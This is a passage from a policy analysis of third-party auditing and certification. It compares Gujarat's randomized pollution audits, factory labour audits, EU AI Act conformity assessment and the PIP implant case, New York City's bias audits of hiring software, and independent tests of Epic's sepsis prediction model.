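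Back-checks on their own may also have made auditors' reports more accurate. When the researchers began back-checking factories in the old system, auditors whose clients had recently been visited reported more accurately at factories in that system. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

### Where the result may not carry over

Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same technology and standard procedures, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. A large gap between their readings was therefore good evidence that the auditor was wrong. Two honest testers of a hiring tool or a patient-alert system, however, could choose different measures of failure and reach different conclusions. A regulator would have to choose one measure before it could pay AI assessors for accuracy.

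The regulator in Gujarat could also punish factories severely, and in the year before the trial it had cut off utilities to about 10 percent of them. If a regulator can't or won't act on bad findings, making reports more honest may not change what companies do.

Random assignment needs enough competent auditors to choose from. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the study each year, whereas few organisations can evaluate frontier AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client's business takes a lot of work to learn, which would suit audits of AI developers. But longer assignments give auditors and clients more time to become friendly. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors too.

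### Evidence from factory labour audits

Clothing, electronics and toy brands often hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a factory in Pakistan burned down weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Hundreds of workers died, some behind locked emergency exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories. Auditors found an average of about 6.5 violations per audit. They found 8 percent fewer when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit.

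This is useful evidence because the payer varied while the auditing company stayed the same. It suggests that who pays matters, though not hugely. But the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so even an auditor paid by the factory had a reason to satisfy the brand. The effect of who pays could be larger where the factory also chooses the auditor, as it did in Gujarat.

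The people on the team mattered about as much. Teams found 4 percent fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. They found more if their members had taken more of the company's training courses, and seven extra courses added about one violation to the number found per audit. Experience helped too, but each extra year added less. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. All-female teams found about 6 percent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams found about 7 percent more.

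Staff rotation and better training could therefore improve audits even if the client keeps paying. But Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could not tell whether audits that listed more violations were more accurate. They also did not assign payers or teams at random. The auditing company said it chose teams mainly by language and availability, which makes bias less likely, but conditions at a factory could still have changed between audits for reasons the data don't capture.

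### What Gujarat adopted

Gujarat extended parts of the new system to the whole state in early 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the factory nor the regulator chooses them. The factory still pays, but at a fixed price. The regulator was still assigning auditors at random in April 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

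The back-checks were not kept up as well. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said the new guidelines required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reported in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that as of 2019 officials were only reading the reports, and no one was visiting the factory a second time. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, could explain the lack of second visits.

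Gujarat therefore adopted something close to the "random assignment only" row in the table, and no published study seems to have measured whether false reports fell statewide. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), did examine 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues* found mismatches between the auditors' air readings and data from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. These could reflect measurements on different days, but a prompt back-check could help explain them. Back-checking would also have been hard to start, because the state had abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018.

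Other Indian states considered similar reforms. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh held wide consultations, but neither had changed its system by 2019, and both still relied on factories to certify their own compliance.

The national government then issued the Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. The rules assign auditors at random and bar them from projects where they have financial, family or past consulting ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need repeat audits by regulators and pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

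## European product rules: breast implants, private certifiers and the AI Act

Factories in Gujarat still pay for their pollution audits but can no longer choose the auditor. In the European Union, a manufacturer that needs a certifier usually chooses and pays it, and many manufacturers don't need one. The EU modeled its 2024 AI Act on these product rules. The Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk, and in seven of them the company that makes the system assesses it before sale without an outside certifier.

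### When a maker can approve its own product

Conformity assessment is the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Depending on the product, the maker either can do all the checks itself or needs a notified body, a private certifier that a member state has authorised.

Most EU product laws draw on eight standard procedures, known as modules A to H (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). Under module A, the maker checks its own design and production. Under module B, a notified body examines the design, and the maker then ensures under module C that the units it produces match the examined design. Under module H, the notified body assesses the maker's quality management system, the written procedures a company follows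 to design, make and check its products.

The choice of procedure can depend on whether the maker applies harmonised standards. European standards organisations write these technical documents at the European Commission's request, and authorities presume that a product built to them meets the legal requirements they cover. Some laws, such as the one on toys, let a maker that applies the standards assess its own products without a notified body.

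A maker that needs a notified body hires one under a commercial contract, so the notified body has the same reason as an American hospital accreditor to keep its client happy. A national accreditation body checks and continues to monitor the notified body's competence, and a public notifying authority decides whether to designate it. According to *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the authority then reports the designation to the Commission and the other member states. A certificate issued in one country lets the maker sell throughout the EU, so a patient in Germany may depend on a certifier that a French company chose.

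### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. TÜV's approval allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants. In 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. TÜV had been auditing the company for more than a decade without testing the silicone in the implants on sale.

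Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), she argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone.

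The German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of TÜV. The Court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

This rule is a weak protection against fraud, because a certifier that doesn't test products or read invoices is unlikely to come across the evidence that would oblige it to do so. But it is reasonable for honest manufacturers, most of whom would otherwise pay for searches that found nothing.

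The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the product's end users, but left national courts to decide whether those users can claim damages from them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). National courts disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had found TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it (National Law Review, *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, but France's highest civil court revived the claims in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent and liable to victims.

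Such liability gives a certifier a reason to be careful, as the penalty does in the Gujarat example. But French courts took more than a decade after the fraud came to light to impose it, and the victims needed proof of what was inside the implants.

### Auditing a system and testing a product

TÜV's work shows the difference between auditing a management system and testing a product. An auditor might ask whether PIP had a procedure for checking the silicone it bought, and whether its records showed staff following it. A product tester would take an implant from a hospital's shelf and analyse the gel. A company can pass the audit while selling a dangerous product, because it writes the records itself. A test can also mislead if the company chooses the sample.

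For a recruitment tool, an auditor could check whether the vendor has a procedure for finding bias, has assigned someone to run it and keeps the results. A tester could submit thousands of pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name or sex and count how often the tool ranks one above the other. If the vendor's procedure uses a poor measure of bias, the audit might find nothing wrong, but the test could still reveal bias in the tool.

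Testing is not always better, because a test covers one version of a product at one time, and a company with good procedures is more likely to notice when a later version goes wrong. Jacobs and colleagues argue that examining the product alone is inconclusive for AI systems that keep learning after sale, or whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. They want certifiers to examine both the system and the organisation behind it, and to keep monitoring while the system is in use. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which supervises certifiers, so they have some professional interest in a larger role for outside assessment. But their argument is sound, and PIP is an example of what can happen when a certifier relies too much on the organisation's own account.

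The EU changed its medical device rules after the breast implant scandal. Under the Medical Devices Regulation of April 2017, notified bodies must audit each manufacturer without notice at least once every five years and test samples of its devices.

### Which AI systems need a certifier

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, and not all of these need an outside check. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the procedures, though the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since replaced part of the article. A system can qualify as high-risk in two main ways. It can have a use listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications. It can also be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that product's own law requires an outside assessment.

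| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Listed uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider alone |
| Listed biometric uses, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
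| Listed biometric uses, if those standards and specifications don't exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever must assess the product under its own law, usually a notified body |
| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | Depends on separate rules for those sectors |

The "provider" is the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and sells it under its own name. The biometric uses are identifying people remotely (for example, by face recognition), sorting them into categories by their physical traits, and recognizing their emotions. If one of these systems needs a notified body and is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead of a private certifier.

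The rule for products has an exception where a product's law lets the maker avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. The maker can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI, but only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. For example, a toy maker that follows only the toy standards can't assess a toy containing high-risk AI without a notified body.

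The Act also exempts some systems on the list that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. The provider makes that judgment, records it and registers the system. In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security, an authority can allow a system onto the market before its assessment is complete (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide*, 2025).

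### A recruitment tool, step by step

A vendor might sell software that reads CVs for warehouse jobs and ranks the applicants. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. The vendor can't use the exemption for narrow tasks, because the tool profiles people. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, sets out the vendor's duties, which begin long before the assessment.

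First, the vendor sets up a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk, incident reports and staff responsibilities. It then identifies foreseeable risks, such as the tool ranking women lower because many have employment gaps. It checks that its training data are sufficiently representative and looks for bias in them. The tool has to record events automatically, let a person at the employer oversee and override it, and be suitably accurate and secure.

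The vendor puts the evidence into a technical file, which describes how the tool works, where the data came from, how the vendor tested it and what the results were. The file includes dated and signed test reports, a list of the standards the vendor applied and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form.

The assessment itself, known as internal control, is short. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor does three things:

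1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its technical file to decide whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring it, match the technical file.

The vendor then signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the technical file and declaration for 10 years. It must also keep any of the tool's logs that it controls for at least six months. The public can see the declaration and the instructions for employers in the database, but not the full technical file.

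Suppose the vendor's tests show that the tool shortlists 30 percent of men and 24 percent of equally qualified women. Unlike Gujarat's pollution rules, the Act sets no numerical limit on such a gap, so the vendor, which has a financial interest in the answer, has to decide whether the gap is acceptable.

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For a tool that keeps learning, changes that the vendor planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This avoids repeated reassessment of frequently updated software, but a vendor that assesses its own system also decides whether a change is substantial.

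### What a notified body would do

If the vendor sold emotion-recognition software instead and had no complete set of standards to follow, it would need a notified body. Selling it for use on employees at work would generally be illegal, but other uses are allowed. The vendor can choose any notified body designated for that kind of system. It must declare that it has not made the same application to another, which at least stops it from applying to several and keeping the most favourable answer.

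The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure. The notified body assesses the quality management system and examines the technical file. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the vendor's don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model only if other reasonable ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient. After approval, it carries out periodic audits and may test the system again.

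This is a much broader job than a pure system audit. But a certifier that is satisfied with the vendor's test results doesn't have to run the software. Annex VII also doesn't mention unannounced visits, although the device rules would require them for AI in medical devices. A dishonest vendor could show the certifier one version and sell another, much as PIP documented one silicone and used another in its implants. Comparing the certified version with copies in use would catch this, and should be cheaper than analysing silicone.

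AI inside products nearly got a weaker version of this procedure. The original Act required the notified body to examine the technical file and data, but not necessarily the quality management system. In 2025 the Commission proposed adding an audit of that system and deleting the reference to the file and data. Jacobs and colleagues objected that, under some product laws, a certifier could then approve the organisation without assessing the AI. BSI (2026), a British certifier with a commercial interest in the work, also asked lawmakers to restore notified bodies' power to examine data. The final amendments include both the audit and the examination of the file and data.

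The amendments also introduced an unusual arrangement for some biometric systems. If a company builds such a system on its own general-purpose AI model, or puts one into a very large online platform or search engine, the Commission is generally responsible for any outside assessment. The Commission must assign the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the assignment immediately if the body does it badly. The company pays the notified body directly. As in Gujarat after 2015, the company still pays for the assessment but no longer chooses who does it. The arrangement covers few systems, since most high-risk uses need no outside assessment.

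### Why lawmakers chose self-assessment

Lawmakers gave their reasons in the Act's preamble, in a passage the European Commission publishes as *Recital 125*. They accepted that the complexity and risks of these systems made outside assessment important. But professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and the risks of systems such as hiring tools are different, so lawmakers thought it right to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

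This argument about competence is reasonable. An engineer who knows how to test a lift may not know how to measure discrimination in hiring, and a certificate from an unqualified assessor could give employers false confidence. The argument is less convincing as a reason to have no outside check at all, because a public authority or a university team could examine a sample of systems even if there were too few certifiers to approve every one.

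The Commission can later require notified bodies for the seven self-assessed areas without new legislation, although either the European Parliament or the Council could block the change. It would have to consider how well internal control protects people and whether there are enough certifiers. Judging how well people are protected requires evidence from outside self-assessment, because a system with an undetected fault looks the same in the vendor's own files as a system without one.

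Jacobs and colleagues criticise internal control because the provider assesses its quality management system only once. A provider that uses a notified body faces continuing audits of that system, but a provider that assesses itself does not. The Act still requires the self-assessing provider to monitor its product after sale, but no one outside checks that it does.

They also found that some dangerous products escape the high-risk category. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's law requires outside assessment, so a product exempt from that assessment is also exempt from the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt. Made-to-order diagnostic software could therefore avoid both the notified body and the Act's rules on data and human oversight, even if a mistake could kill the patient. The device rules still apply, but lawmakers wrote most of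 the older product laws without AI in mind. This gap seems to be an accident of drafting, and it is harder to defend than the decision to let hiring vendors assess themselves.

### Delayed rules, late standards and few certifiers

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for AI in products. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, blaming delays in producing standards and in setting up the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act depends on.

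Systems already on sale before those dates don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. If the vendor of the warehouse tool releases it in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it can keep selling the tool without an assessment. AI systems are less likely than lifts to stay exempt because they are updated more often, but the rule still gives vendors a reason to launch early. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

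When there are no harmonised standards or common specifications to apply, a provider of biometric software must have its system assessed by a notified body. A recruitment vendor without standards still assesses its own system, with only the AI Act's general wording as a guide. The vendor therefore has the most freedom to interpret the law while its meaning is still unsettled.

There are also few certifiers ready to do the work. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March 2026 that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation shows that a body is competent, but a notifying authority must also designate the body before it can issue certificates. That designation covers only particular kinds of AI, which authorities identify with a new list of codes. For example, remote identification and emotion recognition have separate codes, and other codes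 cover underlying technologies such as generative AI.

To avoid a shortage of notified bodies for AI in products, the amendments let bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them before they are separately designated under the Act. A public authority must already have checked that these bodies meet some of the Act's requirements, including those on independence and expertise. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for the new designation, about six months before the rules for AI in products begin.

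### Checks after sale

Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it, demand its technical file and data, order repairs and take it off the market. For self-assessed systems, this is the first time the law provides for a check by someone the provider has neither chosen nor paid. The provider must also report serious incidents. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify.

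A national authority supervises the recruitment vendor if it uses another company's general-purpose model, but the Commission's AI Office does so if the vendor trained the model itself. The AI Office can order access to the system, inspect offices, question staff and appoint independent experts and auditors. It can also fine the vendor and must publish decisions that find a breach. An evaluation by experts it appointed could meet all the conditions for independent evaluation, as long as they got the access they needed.

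But the AI Office chooses when to use these powers. The Act also doesn't require authorities to recheck a set share of self-assessed systems, whereas the Gujarat trial set a share of auditors' readings to be rechecked. An authority that waits for complaints will mostly find faults that somebody outside the company has already noticed. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but a rejected applicant can't see how the system ranked everyone else, so the people affected by a pattern of bias may be unable to detect it even if it is obvious in the vendor's data.

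*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most member states were behind schedule in designating their authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the Commission was still facing criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The postponement gives authorities more time to hire staff before vendors begin filing their declarations. Checking a random sample of the first recruitment tools would show how far the vendors' own tests can be trusted.

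## New York City's required audits of hiring software

The EU's postponed rules will let companies that sell software for ranking job applicants assess it themselves, without an outside certifier. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, and to publish the results. But the employer hires the auditor and decides whether the law covers its software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for published audits from 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found 18.

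### Which tools need an audit, and who decides

The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in choosing candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP counts a tool as covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment.

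Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how it uses the software, and outsiders can't see that. Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring CVs. One bases 60 percent of each decision on the score, so it needs an audit. The other gives equal weight to the score, a recruiter's opinion and a written test, so it doesn't. A rejected applicant has no formal way to challenge either bank's view of whether the law applies.

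Lobbying probably helped to create this gap. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Those who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had pushed for a narrower definition. Civil society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition and industry groups asked to keep it. The city kept it.

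The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but can collect a fee from the employer and may want to be hired again the next year. The audit is therefore a third-party assessment rather than an independent evaluation. Nobody licenses the auditors. Some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another of their own departments was independent enough.

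The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. The summary includes the number of applicants in each group, how often the tool selected them or gave them a high score, and how many applicants the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool and that they can request a different process, although the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it. Violations cost $500 to $1,500 per day.

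### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main number in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the software advances 200 of the men and 140 of the women. The selection rates are 40 percent and 35 percent:

*impact ratio for women = 35% ÷ 40% = 0.875*

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't require software to meet it or any other threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, though it might face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

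Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 140 ÷ 500, or 28 percent, and their impact ratio would be 0.70. If all were women and it advanced them, their selection rate would be 240 ÷ 500, or 48 percent. Women would then be the most-selected group, with a ratio of 1.0, and the men's ratio would be 0.83. The published figure of 0.875 for women is consistent with both cases.

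Missing data is common in audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83 percent of them, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, this information was missing for most applicants. Where audits disclosed how many applicants lacked this information, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which makes the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to the same group. The share fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

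### What the required audit leaves out

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the 100 highest scorers are 80 men and 20 women, and the employer interviews only them, 16 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women get interviews. The ratio between those interview rates is 0.25, and the audit doesn't have to include it.

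The required audit also doesn't measure whether the tool predicts good work. Software that picked applicants at random from a large pool would have a ratio close to 1.0 but be useless to the employer. The auditor doesn't have to check for bias by age, disability or religion. The auditor also doesn't have to find out how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants, so someone who sees a ratio of 0.75 and asks for a human reviewer may be choosing a more biased process.

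If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use "test data". They did so in 16 percent of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. In at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so that audit did not measure how the tool treats people.

Auditors can also pool real data from several employers and kinds of job, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. Pooling can hide bias in a particular job if the tool favours one group for warehouse work and another for office work. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

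Despite these gaps, some companies present the audits as proof of fairness. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient, but employers may also have kept failed audits private.

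### The search for published audits

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students from a lecture class at Cornell University to search as job seekers would. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, plus leading internship providers. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

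The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. This turned up two more audits. In total, 18 employers (5 percent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 percent) had posted a notice to applicants, including 11 that had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

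The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the share of employers posting audits may differ for other kinds of jobs. The list also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot search, which probably made the 5 percent figure too high.

The other 95 percent didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software, or may have decided that their software isn't covered. Others may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. Some may have paid for an audit and illegally kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

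There is some evidence that employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

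An employer has a good financial reason to hide a bad audit. The city's fine for a single continuing violation can't exceed $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win much more in a discrimination case. In the terms of the Gujarat example, the gain from hiding the audit is large and the chance of exposure is small. Still, some employers publish low ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits they studied. This is compatible with the earlier figure, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

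The law did make some employers reconsider their software. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, and an auditor said the process had prompted clients to think about how they use AI. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replace a tool may be just as biased.

### What the auditors described

The auditors' biggest practical problem was getting data. The law puts its duties on employers, partly because the city has little power over software vendors based elsewhere, but those vendors often hold the records an auditor needs. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access.

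Some clients also made audits difficult by sharing little data at first and giving full access only after early results suggested a problem. One auditor compared clients' reactions to bad results to the stages of grief, starting with a claim that they must have sent the wrong data. Other clients said their tools couldn't be biased because they had never recorded anyone's race or sex. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess these characteristics, but interviewees said it still happened, often from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

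The rules also leave the auditor a lot of choice. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify how the auditor should get access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows from a client's data that gave "stellar results", but that they would never do so. The same auditor thought the impact ratio made the statistics unreliable because the city's formula uses whichever group was selected most as the basis for comparison. In older discrimination analysis, the analyst chooses which groups to compare before seeing the data.

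The interviewees also disagreed about independence. Some thought an auditor shouldn't advise a client on fixing the tool, and two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others saw no conflict, and one said they could do a better audit after helping the client improve its data. An auditor who does this is partly judging their own work, even if the audit is better, as hospital accreditors do when they sell mock inspections. Two interviewees said advice also paid better than audits.

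These views come from people who agreed to talk during the law's first six months and who may be blaming vendors and clients for their own problems. But in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company makes software for these audits, also list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the law's problems.

### The state's check on the city

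In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received extremely few. Wright and colleagues had not heard of any complaints by the time they published their study in 2024.

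The low number is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants usually can't tell whether a tool is covered, and those who wanted to complain could easily fail to reach DCWP. When state auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls went to the wrong place, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public postings. In its own review, DCWP had not used the workbook it had written for the purpose or consulted the technical experts available to it at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

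The gap is large, but it isn't comparable with the miss rates of hospital accreditors. The 17 are potential violations that nobody has ruled on, and one company could account for several of them. Employers also often replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the two teams may not always have read the same document. On the other hand, the 32 companies came from Cornell researchers' and the ACLU's lists of employers with published audits, so neither review could find companies that ignored the law completely.

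DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to direct complaints properly, consult the city's technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

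However, DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations, although it might look at some. This weakens its claim about compliance, since an agency that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it.

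DCWP got a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to companies, reports that the agency also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. DCWP now has more capacity to ask employers that have posted nothing how much weight they give their software's scores, information that applicants and researchers lack.

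## AI in hospitals: vendors' claims, outside tests and a new certificate

Auditors of hiring tools in New York often struggled to get records from software vendors. Hospitals hold their own patients' records, so their researchers can count the patients an alert tool missed. They have done so repeatedly with software that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released the software in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals had installed it by 2021. That year, researchers in Michigan published what they described as the first independent test, which found that the software performed much worse than Epic had reported. Since June 2026 the Joint Commission, the country's largest hospital accreditor, has offered hospitals a certificate for using AI responsibly, but it doesn't certify the tools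 themselves.

### What Epic reported and what Michigan found

The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a risk score and recalculates it every 15 minutes. If the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, the software alerts staff. Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Epic reported an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

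The Michigan researchers reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at their university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis using criteria from Medicare and the CDC, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63.

Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The hospitals used an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the stays with sepsis and sent alerts in 18 percent of all stays. These counts come from *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the federal heart and lung institute that supported the research. The rest of the table is calculated from them.

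| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | about 6,080 | about 29,820 | 35,903 |
| Total | about 6,920 | about 31,530 | 38,455 |

Four common measures of accuracy come from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged: 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33 percent.
- Specificity is the share of stays without sepsis in which the model sent no alert: 29,820 ÷ 35,903, or 83 percent.
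- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis: 843 ÷ 6,920, or 12 percent.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who didn't have sepsis: 29,820 ÷ 31,530, or 95 percent.

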